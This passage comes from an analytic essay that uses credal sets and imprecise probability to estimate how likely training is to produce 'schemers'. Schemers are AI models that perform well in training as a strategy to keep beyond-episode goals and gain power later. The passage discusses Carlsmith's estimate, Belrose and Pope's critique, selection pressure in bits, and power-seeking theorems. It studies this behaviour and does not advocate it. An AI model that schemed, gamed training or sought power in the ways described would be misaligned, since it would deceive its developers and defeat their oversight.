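A density-ratio class does not have this problem, because discarding low-reward goals leaves the odds between any two remaining goals unchanged. With an even baseline and *k* = 2, no goal can be more than twice as probable as another. The class permits small distortions across all the goals but no large ones, whereas a contamination class permits a large distortion if its total weight is small. For the sixteen goals with an even baseline, shifting 10 percent of the probability onto the training saint gives a measure that is in the contamination class with ε = 10 percent. That measure is not in the density-ratio class with *k* = 2, because the saint's goal becomes about 2.8 times as probable as any other. Making every non-schemer goal exactly twice as probable as every schemer goal gives a measure that is in the density-ratio class but not in the contamination class, because each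 schemer goal then has a probability of 5 percent and the contamination class requires at least 5.6 percent.

Which measures count as symmetric depends on which goals can be swapped without changing the probabilities. If any two high-reward goals can be swapped, the only symmetric measure is the even spread over goals. If only goals in the same class can be swapped, paperclips and staples must be equally probable, but the four classes can have any shares of the total probability. This second set includes both the even spread over goals and the even spread over classes. It also includes measures that give scheming probability 1 and measures that give it probability 0, so it constrains the probability of scheming no more than the vacuous set does.

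Bradley distinguishes knowing that two possibilities are alike from merely lacking a reason to think they differ. If we know they are alike, he would require every member of the set to respect the symmetry. If we only lack a reason to think they differ, he would require only that the set as a whole stay the same when we swap the labels. Benétreau-Dupin's three measures, each of which gives 90 percent to a different goal, meet this weaker requirement, because swapping paperclips and staples turns one member into another and leaves the set unchanged. However, Gert de Cooman and Enrique Miranda have proved that only the vacuous set meets even the weaker requirement under every possible transformation. Ignorance alone therefore can't give us an informative symmetric set, so we need positive knowledge that SGD treats certain goals alike.

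Such knowledge might come from the way a network stores its goal. Carlsmith notes that in some discussions of scheming, a network has a "goal slot" separate from the machinery for achieving goals, so that one could replace its contents and leave everything else in place. If networks worked like this, swapping paperclips for staples would change little, and treating the two alike would be reasonable. Belrose and Pope doubt that SGD builds networks this way. They observe that training a whole network for one task usually works better than assembling it from reusable modules. They also cite Beren Millidge's argument that a network with full flexibility about goals has to keep extra information that it would use only for other goals. If he is right, a network with the goal of making paperclips may differ throughout from one with the goal of making staples, and SGD could easily favor one of them.

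### The overfitting test

We can test these rules on a question whose answer is known. In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope apply Carlsmith's steps to overfitting, where a network fits the training examples without learning the pattern behind them. They say a network must implement a fairly specific function to generalize, while an overfitting network can do almost anything on examples it has not seen. By Carlsmith's steps, there are therefore "more" overfitting networks, and other things equal we should expect SGD to select one.

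Belrose and Pope use the example of a network that Caballero and colleagues trained to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums, and the training set contained 992 problems. About 10 to the power of 430 million functions get all 992 right. Belrose and Pope report that the proportion of these with more than 50 percent accuracy on the other problems is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. If we choose one of these functions at random, it gets each unseen sum right with a probability of 1/19,999. The chance that it gets at least half of them right is therefore roughly one in 10 to the power of 185 million, yet networks trained on this problem do generalize.

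Suppose someone had used the even spread over these functions as a baseline before the experiment. Every measure in a contamination class with ε = 5 percent would have given generalization, which is what occurred, a probability of barely more than 5 percent at most. A density-ratio class would have done much worse. To contain even one measure that gave generalization an even chance, it would have needed a *k* of about 10 to the power of 185 million, which no one would have chosen by feel.

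Requiring full symmetry among the functions would have left only the even spread, which gives the same bad result. The named list would have survived because it includes a simplicity measure, and the rule for addition has a far shorter description than nearly all the other functions that agree with it on 992 problems. The vacuous set would also have survived, but only because it makes no predictions.

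This was a natural mistake. Before deep learning, many researchers assumed that a model with more parameters than data points was bound to overfit. Belrose and Pope quote a popular 2006 textbook that argues this using polynomials, since infinitely many high-order polynomials pass through any set of points and almost all of them are useless between and beyond those points. A set that excluded every measure favoring generalization would have looked sensible then, but every measure in it would have wrongly favored overfitting. So a credal set over goals should not depend on the assumption that SGD's inductive biases are weak.

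Carlsmith accepts that his hazy counting argument would have given overfitting substantial probability, but he denies that this would have been a mistake at the time. He extends the story about Bob. Suppose we learn that Bob also went out for entertainment last week, in a city with a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. We would have given the cinema a high probability, but he played golf. This doesn't mean we have to ignore the number of restaurants when we guess where he ate. Trying to be agnostic about someone's preferences will often lead us to give high probabilities to things that turn out to be false.

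The reply works for someone who held a wide set, because that person would have taken overfitting seriously without ruling out the alternative. It fails if every measure in the set made overfitting nearly certain. In that case, the success of neural networks had negligible probability under the whole set, and the sensible response is to distrust the rule that generated the set.

The success of neural networks might also be direct evidence against schemers. Carlsmith agrees that this is possible but asks which property SGD is supposed to favor. If SGD prefers models of some type X, and schemers are not of type X, then we have learned something about scheming. But X can't be "behaves similarly in training and afterward", because a schemer pursues the same goal throughout. Simplicity is a better candidate, though a schemer may have a simpler goal than a training saint.

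Belrose and Pope say that deep learning is strongly biased toward networks that generalize as people want, since it would otherwise have no economic use. That seems true of the networks we can check. But a schemer would also do what people want, and be just as useful, for as long as this served its plans. The evidence from generalization therefore rules out an even spread over functions, but it doesn't clearly rule out any of the measures that favor schemers.

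### Evidence about SGD's preferences

Other experiments support the claim that SGD's inductive biases are strong. Belrose and Pope describe one in which Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed that networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly, so an inability to represent them doesn't explain the lack of overfitting. Goldstein's team added a term to the training objective that rewarded a network for failing on held-out data. The resulting "poisoned" networks were almost perfect on the training set but scored below 53 percent on the test set, where guessing would give 50. Ordinary SGD reached 98.5 percent on the same test. The poisoned networks were often close to the good ones in parameter space, so ordinary SGD reached good solutions even though there were bad ones near its path.

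Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalize better than narrow ones and never generalize worse. Counting functions would predict the opposite, because a wider network can represent more functions, most of which perform badly on new data. If something similar holds for goals, we can't assume that a larger model is more likely to scheme just because it can represent more goals that lead to scheming.

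Which models SGD favors may also depend on how long training lasts. Carlsmith describes epoch-wise double descent, in which a network reaches zero error on its training data while still doing badly on test data, but its test error falls if training continues. One explanation is that the inductive biases need time to work. If so, the right goal measure for a model whose training stops early may be wrong for the same model after further training, and a set meant to cover both cases has to include both measures.

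These experiments measure how networks generalize on ordinary tasks, so applying the results to goals requires further argument. Belrose and Pope offer one based on depth. They describe modern deep networks as ensembles of shallower ones, and they think scheming involves chains of if-then reasoning that a shallow network would struggle to implement. This is a reason to include measures that assign lower probability to schemers. The argument is weaker for models that write out their reasoning before answering, because they can spread a long chain over many passes through the network.

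Some argue that schemers have an advantage in simplicity because they can have almost any long-term goal, so SGD can select a very simple one. Belrose and Pope reply that "simple" is ambiguous. If it means "has a short description", the length depends on the language, and an efficient language gives short descriptions to probable hypotheses. Calling schemers simple in that sense would just mean calling them probable. To avoid this circularity, anyone who proposes a simplicity measure has to specify the language on other grounds, preferably using evidence about what networks represent easily.

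Carlsmith also says simplicity and speed could matter in two ways. They might matter only because they help a model get reward. For example, a simple goal might take up fewer parameters and leave more for the task. Or SGD might favor them even between models that score equally well. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, has told him that these are two perspectives on the same question, but Carlsmith thinks the difference may still matter. He compares SGD to a house buyer who searches very hard for the lowest price but also has other criteria that we don't understand well. He would predict the buyer's choice by looking at the prices.

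On this view, the measures in the set should put most of their weight on the high-reward models that score best, even if they score only slightly better than the rest. A measure spread evenly over every model above some threshold would then be a poor candidate, and it would matter most whether schemers or non-schemers score slightly higher. Carlsmith finds it plausible that SGD would gain enough by avoiding schemers' extra reasoning to outweigh a substantial disadvantage, and he calls this a key source of hope. By his own account, then, the set should include a measure that strongly favors non-schemers. It should also include one that strongly favors schemers, because no one has shown that the benefit of a simpler goal is always smaller than the benefit of avoiding the extra reasoning.

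### Is choosing a set just as arbitrary?

Jon Williamson's objection, that the boundaries of a set are as arbitrary as a single probability, applies to ε and *k*. Someone who picks ε = 10 percent has no better argument for that number than someone who says the probability of scheming is exactly 25 percent. The choice of baseline, which comes before the choice of ε or *k*, raises the same difficulty.

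In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on imprecise probabilities, Bradley says that the credal committee should contain every prior consistent with the evidence. On this view, the evidence determines the set, so we don't choose it.

The appeal to evidence has a price, which Clinton Castro and Casey Hart have pointed out. If the set must contain every prior that the evidence allows, it will contain some very stubborn ones, and we seem to have no right to remove them just because they are inconvenient. Bradley responds with a model of a coin of unknown bias. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, each prior in his model gives the next toss a probability of heads equal to

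(γλ + *h*)/(λ + *n*).

Here γ is the initial probability of heads, and λ is how strongly the prior resists new evidence, expressed as a number of imaginary earlier tosses. Suppose γ is one half and we then see eight heads in ten tosses. With λ = 2, the probability of heads rises to 75 percent, but with λ = 90 it rises only to 53 percent. If the set allows every value of λ, some member will always have barely moved, so the interval for heads never narrows. Bradley therefore sets a maximum, λmax. The set then converges on the true bias even if γ can take any value between 0 and 1.

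Bradley defends most of this set by appeal to symmetry. The order of the tosses shouldn't matter, nor should how we label or group the possible outcomes. But these principles don't determine λmax, and stronger ones rule out too much. One further symmetry would force λ to be zero, making us certain before the first toss that the coin will always land the same way. So Bradley lets λmax depend on each person's attitude to epistemic risk, meaning how readily they draw conclusions. He thinks rationality doesn't require everyone to be equally cautious.

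Like λmax, ε and *k* are each a single number, and a larger value of either admits more measures. But Bradley does not discuss ε or *k*, and his defense doesn't apply well to them.

With a coin, the choice of λmax matters less as evidence accumulates. After *n* tosses, the interval for heads has width λmax/(*n* + λmax). After a thousand tosses, the width is about 0.2 percentage points if λmax is 2 and 1 point if λmax is 10, so a bold person and a cautious person nearly agree. To get the same result for scheming, developers would have to train many models in the same way and find out the real goal of each one. Without such a record, people who start with different values of ε or *k* have no evidence to bring their estimates closer.

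Choosing *k* also means making a claim about SGD, at least for someone who treats the members of the set as candidates for a true distribution. Someone who sets *k* to 2 is claiming that SGD never shifts the odds between two high-reward goals by more than a factor of two. That may be false, regardless of the person's willingness to take risks. In the addition example, SGD shifted the odds between functions by a factor with 185 million digits. It may shift the odds between goals much less, but showing that would take evidence.

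Bradley's appeal to symmetry also doesn't support any set built around an even spread over goals. He wants a set that does not change when we split or merge possibilities. When we split reward seeking into twelve versions, the baseline probability of scheming falls from 75 to 44 percent, and the contamination and density-ratio classes shift with it. The vacuous set passes his test. The set that treats goals alike only within each class also passes at the level of the four classes, because splitting a goal doesn't restrict the share its class can have. But neither set constrains the probability of scheming.

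We can still use ε and *k* without knowing their values, by asking how large they could be before a particular conclusion fails. With the even baseline over sixteen goals, "a high-reward model is probably a schemer" holds for every measure in the contamination class if ε is below one third, and for every measure in the density-ratio class if *k* is below 3. Nobody has to defend ε = 10 percent against 11 percent, because the conclusion holds for both. The dispute is about whether SGD might favor non-schemer goals by a factor of three, and we can look for evidence about that.

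The answer depends on how outnumbered the non-schemer goals are. Carlsmith imagines, for illustration, 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every other goal. With an even baseline, the conclusion would then hold for any *k* below 2¹⁰⁰. But he also supposes that a single step of gradient descent can cut the space of remaining goals at least in half, in which case a hundred steps are enough to cancel that ratio. He has heard that training a very large model may take more than a million. SGD needs most of those steps to find a model that performs well at all, so we can't set *k* to two to the power of a million. Still, if a hundred steps' worth of selection could cancel a majority of 2¹⁰⁰ to one, less than two steps' worth could cancel the majority of three to one in our example.

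## How wide is the interval for scheming?

We can summarize the baseline measure by the count ratio *R*, which is the baseline measure of the high-reward goals that lead to scheming divided by that of those that don't. In the sixteen-goal example with equal weights, *R* is 12/4, or 3. The baseline probability of scheming is *R*/(1+*R*), and the interval extends from there by an amount that depends on ε or *k*.

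The theorems that turn *R*, ε and *k* into an interval are well established, but nobody has measured these quantities for a real training process, so the values we use are invented. If we take *R* = 9, the baseline probability of scheming is 90 percent.

### From a count ratio to an interval

In a contamination class, the baseline contributes (1−ε)*R*/(1+*R*) to every measure's probability of scheming. The unknown measure ν adds nothing if it puts all its weight on non-schemer goals, and ε if it puts all its weight on schemer goals. The interval therefore has width ε, whatever the value of *R*. With *R* = 9 and ε = 20 percent, it runs from 72 to 92 percent.

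For the density-ratio class we can use a general formula from Wang, Evans and Nott (2025), in *Robust Bayesian methods using amortized simulation-based inference*. They use these classes to check how far the results of a statistical analysis depend on the prior. They describe a class by two curves, *l* and *u*, which are the lowest and highest relative weights that each possibility may have. Any weights that fit between the curves give a member of the class once we rescale them to add up to 1. To make scheming as improbable as possible, we put every schemer goal on the lower curve and every other goal on the upper one. If *S* is the set of high-reward schemer goals and *N* is the set of other high-reward goals, then

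lower probability of scheming = *l*(*S*) / (*l*(*S*) + *u*(*N*)).

In our class, *l* is the baseline and *u* is *k* times the baseline. The baseline measure of *S* is *R* times that of *N*. Putting schemer goals on the lower curve and the rest on the upper one gives the lower probability, *R*/(*R*+*k*). Doing the reverse gives the upper probability, *kR*/(*kR*+1). Both ends of the interval therefore depend only on *R* and *k*, not on how the baseline treats individual goals.

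| Set | Lower probability | Upper probability | Interval at *R* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contamination class | (1−ε)*R*/(1+*R*) | (1−ε)*R*/(1+*R*) + ε | 72% to 92% (ε = 20%) |
| Density-ratio class | *R*/(*R*+*k*) | *kR*/(*kR*+1) | 75% to 96% (*k* = 3); 50% to 99% (*k* = 9) |
| Even over goals, and even over the four classes | 1/4 | *R*/(1+*R*) | 25% to 90% |
| Vacuous set | 0 | 1 | 0% to 100% |

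The third row applies only when *R* is above 1/3. If *R* is lower, the even spread over goals gives schemers less than 1/4, and the two ends of the interval swap. The 1/4 also depends on Carlsmith's division into four classes. Treating training saints and mis-generalized models as one class would change it to 1/3, and distinguishing only schemers from non-schemers would change it to 1/2.

The same count ratio can therefore yield a narrow probability interval near 1 or no information at all, depending on which set of measures we can defend.

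### What the narrow intervals assume

*Bulk-Calibrated Credal Ambiguity Sets* (2026), a paper on making decisions when the data may be contaminated, proves that the contamination class contains exactly the measures that give every event at least 1−ε times its baseline probability. The class is therefore less cautious than it looks, even though it lets the unknown measure be anything. Every mixture in the class meets the 1−ε bound because the baseline part alone contributes that much. Conversely, if a measure meets the bound, subtracting (1−ε) times the baseline leaves no event with a negative value. The remainder adds up to ε, so it is ε times some measure ν.

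With ε = 20 percent, we assume that SGD never reduces the probability of any set of goals by more than a fifth. If SGD never produced a model that wants staples, the true distribution would lie outside every contamination class with ε below 100 percent and outside every density-ratio class. The interval for scheming could still contain the true probability, because it depends only on the totals for schemers and non-schemers. But a cut of a fifth is tiny compared with what SGD did to the overfitting functions in the addition example.

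The Pari-Mutuel model, which comes from horse racing, gives another way to limit SGD. *Nearly-Linear Uncertainty Measures* (Corsato, Pelessoni and Vicig, 2019) studies a family of sets that includes this model, contamination classes and the vacuous set. In the model, a bookmaker starts from the fair price of each bet and raises it by a fixed proportion δ, up to a maximum of 1. Applied to goals, this means that SGD may eliminate some goals entirely but can't make any set of goals more than 1+δ times as probable as it is under the baseline. If δ is 2, non-schemers can have at most three times their baseline share of 10 percent, so the interval for scheming is 70 to 100 percent.

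This seems more realistic about goals that SGD never produces, but it needs a limit on how much SGD can favor a set of goals. In the addition example, no plausible limit would have been high enough.

### Selection pressure in bits

Carlsmith's example of 2¹⁰⁰ schemer goals for every other goal also lets us interpret *k* in terms of bits of selection, where one bit halves the space of remaining goals. If a bit of selection halves the weight of schemer goals relative to the others, it halves the odds of scheming, and *b* such bits divide the odds by 2ᵇ. So log₂ *k* is the largest selection pressure, in bits, that we think training might exert for or against schemers.

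The values of *k* in the table are small on this scale. A *k* of 3 is about 1.6 bits, and a *k* of 9 is about 3.2 bits. At Carlsmith's illustrative rate, the interval from 50 to 99 percent allows little more than three steps of selection.

With *R* = 2¹⁰⁰, the lower probability of scheming is about 99.9 percent if *k* is 2⁹⁰, 50 percent if *k* is 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.1 percent if *k* is 2¹¹⁰. The upper probability is indistinguishable from 100 percent in every case. The lower probability falls from 99 percent to 1 percent as *k* grows by about 13 bits. When the count ratio is this large, the interval is therefore usually either very narrow and close to 100 percent or almost as wide as the whole scale. To get anything in between, we would have to know the possible selection pressure to within a few bits out of a hundred.

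We know it much less accurately than that. If each of Carlsmith's million updates counts as a full bit against schemers, the lower probability of scheming has about 301,000 zeros after the decimal point, and the upper probability is just as close to 1. This interval is vacuous for any practical purpose, although no finite *k* gives exactly the interval from 0 to 1.

A million updates needn't exert a million bits of pressure on scheming, however. A step that eliminates half of the schemer goals and half of the others leaves the odds between the two groups unchanged, so only selection that distinguishes them counts toward *k*. But a very small amount of such selection is enough to make the interval wide. If one update in nine thousand favored non-schemers by one bit and the rest were neutral, a million updates would exert about 110 bits of pressure.

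Pressures in opposite directions don't necessarily cancel. Suppose that counting favors schemers by 2¹⁰⁰ to one, or 100 bits, and that training makes a million updates. Each update shifts the odds by one bit, in a direction as unpredictable to us as a coin toss. The net shift will typically be about a thousand bits either way, ten times the advantage from counting. In this toy model, a given training process almost always produces schemers or almost never does, and the count raises the chance that it almost always does only from 50 to about 54 percent. Real updates are not independent coin tosses, and nobody knows whether each one shifts the odds by as much as a bit. But the example shows that even a very large majority in the count can have almost no effect on the result.

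### What would bound k?

Arguments about how SGD works could help bound *k*. One claim is that SGD prefers schemers because they can have simpler goals. Carlsmith replies that schemers and non-schemers alike need detailed concepts of honesty, human values and reward, so a schemer's description can be shorter only in whatever part of the network connects a concept to the model's motivation. Suppose that this saves at most five bits. Under a simplicity measure that halves a goal's weight for every extra bit, the advantage to schemers is at most a factor of 32. Using this argument to bound *k* requires knowing how strongly SGD prefers short descriptions. If each extra bit cut a goal's weight to a quarter instead of a half, the maximum factor would be 1,024.

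We may also have reason to limit how much SGD could favor schemers more tightly than how much it could disfavor them. Carlsmith guesses that schemers' extra reasoning counts against them substantially more than their simpler goals count in their favor. Someone sure that SGD never favors schemers over the baseline could set the upper curve for schemer goals equal to the lower one. The formula from Wang and colleagues then gives an interval from *R*/(*R*+*k*) to *R*/(1+*R*), or 50 to 90 percent when *R* and *k* are both 9. The lower end stays the same, because a limit on how much SGD favors schemers doesn't limit how much it disfavors them.

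Reward may exert little pressure between schemer goals. Once a model is training-gaming, it behaves the same way whether its final goal is paperclips or staples, so reward doesn't favor either goal. Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the objection that a schemer's goal might therefore drift during training. The same reasoning supports a small *k* for comparisons between two schemer goals. But the interval for scheming depends on the pressure between schemers and non-schemers. The argument doesn't apply there, because the two kinds of model reason differently and may receive different rewards.

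Carlsmith points out that if training is sufficiently path-dependent, a model that acquires a schemer's goal early may keep it even though SGD would favor another kind of model overall. Most of the million updates would then come too late to change the model's class, so *k* would depend on the few early ones. He also thinks the disadvantage from schemers' reasoning could be negligible next to the other influences on training. Either possibility would make the relevant pressure smaller than the length of the run suggests.

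Experiments could help. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) outlines a research program in which developers guess which properties of training produce signs of scheming, then test the guess, possibly in a setting where the signs are easier to spot. They then train their model without the properties found to be harmful. The signs might include reward hacking (getting reward by exploiting flaws in how it is assigned) or telltale patterns in a model's internal activations.

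Suppose that 30 of 100 models show reliable signs of scheming after training on long tasks, but only 3 of 100 do after training on short ones. The odds differ by a factor of about 14, so a set meant to cover both kinds of training must contain measures that far apart. *k* must then be at least the square root of 14, about 3.7, even if the baseline is exactly in the middle.

Comparisons like this one can therefore show that a proposed *k* is too small but not that it is large enough, because some untested property might shift the odds much more. Developers could instead repeat one training process many times and count the schemers, but that would measure the frequency of scheming directly, so they would hardly need *k*. They would also need a way to identify schemers. Reward hacking isn't a reliable sign, since a model whose only goal is reward, a reward-on-the-episode seeker, may do it too.

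A last option is to ask experts. Wang and colleagues describe a procedure, developed by Rinderknecht and others, for eliciting beliefs about a single unknown quantity. An expert gives ranges of plausible probabilities, and the statistician finds the smallest density-ratio class consistent with them. Asking directly for the probability of scheming would be circular. If an expert said it could be as low as 10 percent, the smallest suitable *k* with *R* = 9 would be 81, and the lower end of our interval would just be the expert's 10 percent. We would need to ask about something else, such as how much more often SGD might produce one particular goal than another.

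Even good answers to such questions could combine to give a very wide interval. Suppose we trust experts to bound the effects of simplicity, speed and training data at a factor of 3 each. If all three might push the same way, *k* is 27, and the interval at *R* = 9 runs from 25 percent to more than 99 percent. Wang and colleagues warn of a similar problem when statisticians combine separate bounds on many parameters, which makes the resulting uncertainty too conservative. Evidence that the biases are unlikely to line up would narrow the interval, but we don't have such evidence for SGD.

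### The published estimates

Carlsmith's 25 percent is the best-known estimate of the probability of scheming. Among later estimates, Belrose and Pope give 0.1 percent or less. A web page called *Scheming Likelihood Assessment* gives 1.7 percent for systems like GPT-4, 10.5 percent for systems two to four years ahead, 31.2 percent for those five to ten years ahead and 51.7 percent for superhuman systems without targeted countermeasures. The page's figures are weak evidence, since one decimal place implies an accuracy that nobody has in this field. They also cover more kinds of strategic deception than Carlsmith's definition of scheming does.

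The table shows how much selection against schemers would reconcile each of the three sources' estimates with a given *R*, although none of the sources derives its estimate from a count ratio. Each entry is the smallest selection pressure for which the density-ratio interval extends down to the estimate.

| Estimate | Probability of scheming | Bits needed if *R* = 9 | Bits needed if *R* = 2¹⁰⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|
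| *Scheming Likelihood Assessment*, superhuman systems | 51.7% | 3.1 | 99.9 |
| Carlsmith | 25% | 4.8 | 101.6 |
| *Scheming Likelihood Assessment*, systems like GPT-4 | 1.7% | 9.0 | 105.9 |
| Belrose and Pope | 0.1% | 13.1 | 110.0 |

Carlsmith's probability estimate and Belrose and Pope's differ by a factor of 250, but by only about 8.4 bits of selection, whatever the count ratio. If SGD can exert roughly one bit of relevant pressure per step, less than ten steps' worth separates a serious risk from a negligible one. Theoretical arguments about the amount of pressure are far less accurate than that, so it is not surprising that careful people reach such different estimates.

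Carlsmith's estimate isn't directly comparable with our intervals, though, because it already allows for the possibility that scheming is a poor strategy. The counting argument assumes that almost any long-term goal would give a model a reason to scheme. Let *q* be the probability that this is true, and suppose for simplicity that no model schemes if it is false. We then multiply both ends of the interval by *q*. With *R* = 9 and *k* = 3, someone who arrives at 25 percent overall must have a *q* between 26 and 33 percent. If we think *q* could be anywhere from 20 to 80 percent, the interval widens from 75 to 96 percent to 15 to 77 percent.

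An estimate of 25 percent could therefore come from someone who thinks that schemer goals are a large majority but that scheming probably isn't worthwhile for a model, or from someone who is confident that scheming is worthwhile but expects SGD to select against it. The two would disagree about which experiments to run, and we can't tell from the estimate alone which view it reflects.

No one seems to have published an interval for the probability of scheming derived from a set of measures over AI goals. The figures in *Scheming Likelihood Assessment* run from 1.7 to 51.7 percent, but they are separate estimates for systems of increasing ability, so they do not form an interval for any one system. The gap between Belrose and Pope's estimate and Carlsmith's reflects a disagreement between people, and neither source claims that every measure consistent with the evidence gives a probability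 between the two.

### Is a number worth reporting?

Carlsmith gives two reasons for stating a probability even though he hasn't calculated it. He thinks loose subjective probabilities often sharpen a debate, and that they force an author to combine all the considerations into an overall view. The dispute with Belrose and Pope supports the first reason. If both sides had said only that scheming was "possible" or "worrying", readers might not have noticed how far apart they were.

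He also acknowledges that the claim is vague, since it concerns a model that performs well "in substantial part" as a way of seeking power, and people may disagree about how large a part is substantial. He hasn't built a quantitative model, although he would be interested to see one, and he considers the analysis more important than the number. Others who repeat the estimate can easily omit its conditions. He thinks training on shorter tasks might lower the risk and greater capability would raise it, so 25 percent doesn't apply to every advanced AI.

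Replacing the number with an interval solves only part of the problem. The interval from 50 to 99 percent depends on a count ratio of 9 and a *k* of 9, and nobody has good evidence for either. Because it looks like the result of a calculation, a reader could easily take it more seriously than an admitted guess. If we widen the set of measures until we can defend it, the interval will probably be so close to vacuous that a developer would learn nothing from it.

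The assumptions behind an estimate seem more useful than the endpoints of the interval. Someone who reports 25 percent could add that they assumed *R* is about 9, scheming is a good strategy, and SGD favors non-schemers by a factor of 27. A critic who thinks the factor is nearer to 3 could then recalculate the probability as 75 percent, and the two could look for evidence about the factor.

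## Which comparisons hold under every measure in the set?

People who can't agree on how probable scheming is may still agree that it is more probable than something else. We can call X robustly more probable than Y if every measure in the credal set gives X a higher probability. Logicians use much the same definition, for example in *The Logic of Cardinality Comparison Without the Axiom of Choice* (2022). *Preferential Structures for Comparative Probabilistic Reasoning* (Harrison-Trainor, Holliday and Icard, 2021) shows that such comparisons obey exactly the same logic as a modified version of a standard method that only ranks possibilities. We can therefore reason about robust comparisons without first agreeing on any numbers.

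Two claims can have overlapping probability intervals even when one is more probable than the other under every measure. In the earlier example with three goals, the intervals for paperclips and staples overlapped under measures A and B, but both measures made paperclips more probable. The comparison no longer holds once we add measure C, which makes staples more probable. To test whether X is robustly more probable than Y, we have to check that μ(X) − μ(Y) is positive under each measure.

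### Claims that contain other claims

Some comparisons need no assumptions about training. Every schemer has a beyond-episode goal, but a model can have such a goal without scheming. For example, a model that wants gold coins over all time may collect them in training just because it likes them. The probability of a beyond-episode goal is the probability of scheming plus the probability of having such a goal without scheming, so it can't be lower than the probability of scheming under any measure, even in the vacuous set.

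Scheming requires a beyond-episode goal, so it can't be more probable than such a goal under any admissible measure. Carlsmith sees reasons to expect beyond-episode goals, since goals may not come with time limits by default, and reasons not to, since training punishes such a goal whenever it leads the model to give up reward now for a later benefit. Developers might also search for situations that tempt a model to do this, and punish it there. If they could show that beyond-episode goals have a probability of at most 10 percent under every admissible measure, the same limit would apply to scheming, and they wouldn't need to settle whether scheming is a good strategy.

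Inclusion can also give a lower bound. Carlsmith distinguishes two routes by which a schemer can get its long-term goals. SGD may create them because they would motivate good performance, or they may arise for some other reason. Scheming is at least as probable as either route. If every measure gives one route at least 5 percent and the other at least 3 percent, and no model counts under both, the lower probability of scheming is at least 8 percent.

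Scheming can be more probable than the claim that good performance protects a model's goals (goal-guarding), because a model can scheme even if that claim is false. Carlsmith describes schemers that don't depend on goal-guarding. They might expect other AIs to share power with them, value AI empowerment for its own sake, or be wrong about whether scheming will work. Evidence against goal-guarding alone therefore doesn't set an upper limit on the probability of scheming.

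### When training can distort the baseline only so far

Suppose X and Y have no goals in common. In the density-ratio class, the worst case for X gives all of X's goals their lowest weight and all of Y's goals their highest. The ratio μ(X)/μ(Y) then falls to μ₀(X)/(*k*μ₀(Y)), so X is robustly more probable than Y exactly when μ₀(X)/μ₀(Y) is greater than *k*.

In the contamination class, the difference between the two probabilities is

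μ(X) − μ(Y) = (1−ε)(μ₀(X) − μ₀(Y)) + ε(ν(X) − ν(Y)).

The worst case for X is an unknown measure ν that puts all its weight on Y, which makes the last term −ε. The difference stays positive exactly when μ₀(X) − μ₀(Y) is greater than ε/(1−ε). If X and Y share goals, we can remove those goals from both before applying either test, because they contribute equally to each.

The table applies the two tests to two comparisons. The first compares scheming with not scheming, to find out whether scheming is more likely than not. The second, from Carlsmith, compares scheming with gaming training to win the developers a raise. The baseline probabilities are invented, with 90 percent for schemers (*R* = 9) and 0.01 percent for raise-seekers.

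| Scheming is more probable than... | Density-ratio class | Contamination class |
|---|---|---|
| No scheming | if *k* is below 9 | if ε is below 44% |
| Gaming training to win developers a raise | if *k* is below 9,000 | if ε is below 47% |

If SGD can distort the odds between goals only by a limited factor, Carlsmith's comparison is a thousand times more secure than the claim that a high-reward model is probably a schemer. He can doubt the strict counting argument and still be confident of the comparison. In the contamination class, the comparison is hardly more secure than that claim, because SGD can put all of ε on a single odd goal, however improbable that goal was to begin with. Once ε reaches 50 percent, no comparison between disjoint claims holds in this class, even if schemer goals outnumber the others by 2¹⁰⁰ to one.

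Carlsmith's comparison also depends on how we divide models into classes. Raise-seekers aren't one of his four classes. If we added them as a fifth and spread probability evenly over the classes, raise-seekers and schemers would each get 20 percent. Carlsmith could reply that too few goals lead to raise-seeking for it to deserve its own class. That seems reasonable, but then the number of goals is already influencing the choice of classes.

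### When outcomes are interchangeable

We can also get robust comparisons by assuming that swapping some outcomes would not change the probabilities. Researchers have used this idea to argue that agents with very different goals would seek power. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that many ways of making decisions tend to favor power because changing the agent's goal can easily redirect them toward it. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, follows earlier theorists in reading "most goals" as most ways of shuffling values among outcomes, but considers a more general kind of agent, which need not add up rewards over time.

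Tarsney's agent moves through a decision tree that ends in one of at least three outcomes. It maximizes expected utility, where each outcome has a utility between 0 and 1. At any point in the tree, each plan the agent could follow produces a lottery, which is a probability distribution over final outcomes. We call the set of these lotteries the agent's menu. Roughly, the agent has more power when its menu is larger.

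We don't know the agent's utility function, so Tarsney treats it as a random draw from a distribution that meets three conditions. The distribution must be symmetric, so that swapping the utilities of any outcomes leaves the probability unchanged. It must be regular, meaning that it rules out no region of possible utility functions. It must also give probability zero to utility functions that value all outcomes equally, because an agent with such a function has no real goals. Tarsney's results have to hold for every distribution that meets these conditions, so he is in effect using a credal set.

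He then defines three strengths of instrumental convergence for an agent choosing between a more powerful position and a less powerful one. Convergence is weak if the agent is at least as likely to choose the more powerful position, strict if it is more likely to choose it, and absolute if it chooses it with probability 1.

Proposition 1 compares a menu of lotteries with a larger menu that contains all of them. The agent can't do worse with the larger menu. For any extra lottery, some utility function makes it better than everything on the smaller menu, and it stays better if we change the utilities slightly. Under regularity, these utility functions have positive probability. The agent picks at random when it is indifferent, so overall it chooses the larger menu more than half the time, which is strict convergence.

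In Proposition 2, the larger menu extends beyond the smaller one in every direction. So for any agent that isn't indifferent between all outcomes, the larger menu has a lottery that improves on its favorite from the smaller menu by shifting a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. All such agents therefore prefer the larger menu.

These conditions are demanding, because most real choices give up some options to gain others. Proposition 3 therefore requires only that the larger menu contain a relabeled copy of the smaller one. By symmetry, the agent is as likely to prefer the original to the copy as the reverse, and adding lotteries to the copy can't make it less attractive. But convergence is only weak. Suppose one position gives coins, paperclips and staples probabilities of (1/2, 1/3, 1/6), while another offers a choice between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). Swapping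 coins and paperclips turns the single lottery into one of the pair, so the position with the pair is more powerful. Yet an agent that prefers coins to paperclips will choose the single lottery, and one with the opposite preference will choose the pair. Symmetry makes these preferences equally likely, so neither position is more likely to be chosen.

| How the larger menu relates to the smaller | Convergence | Does the proof need symmetry? |
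|---|---|---|
| Contains it, plus something extra | Strict | No |
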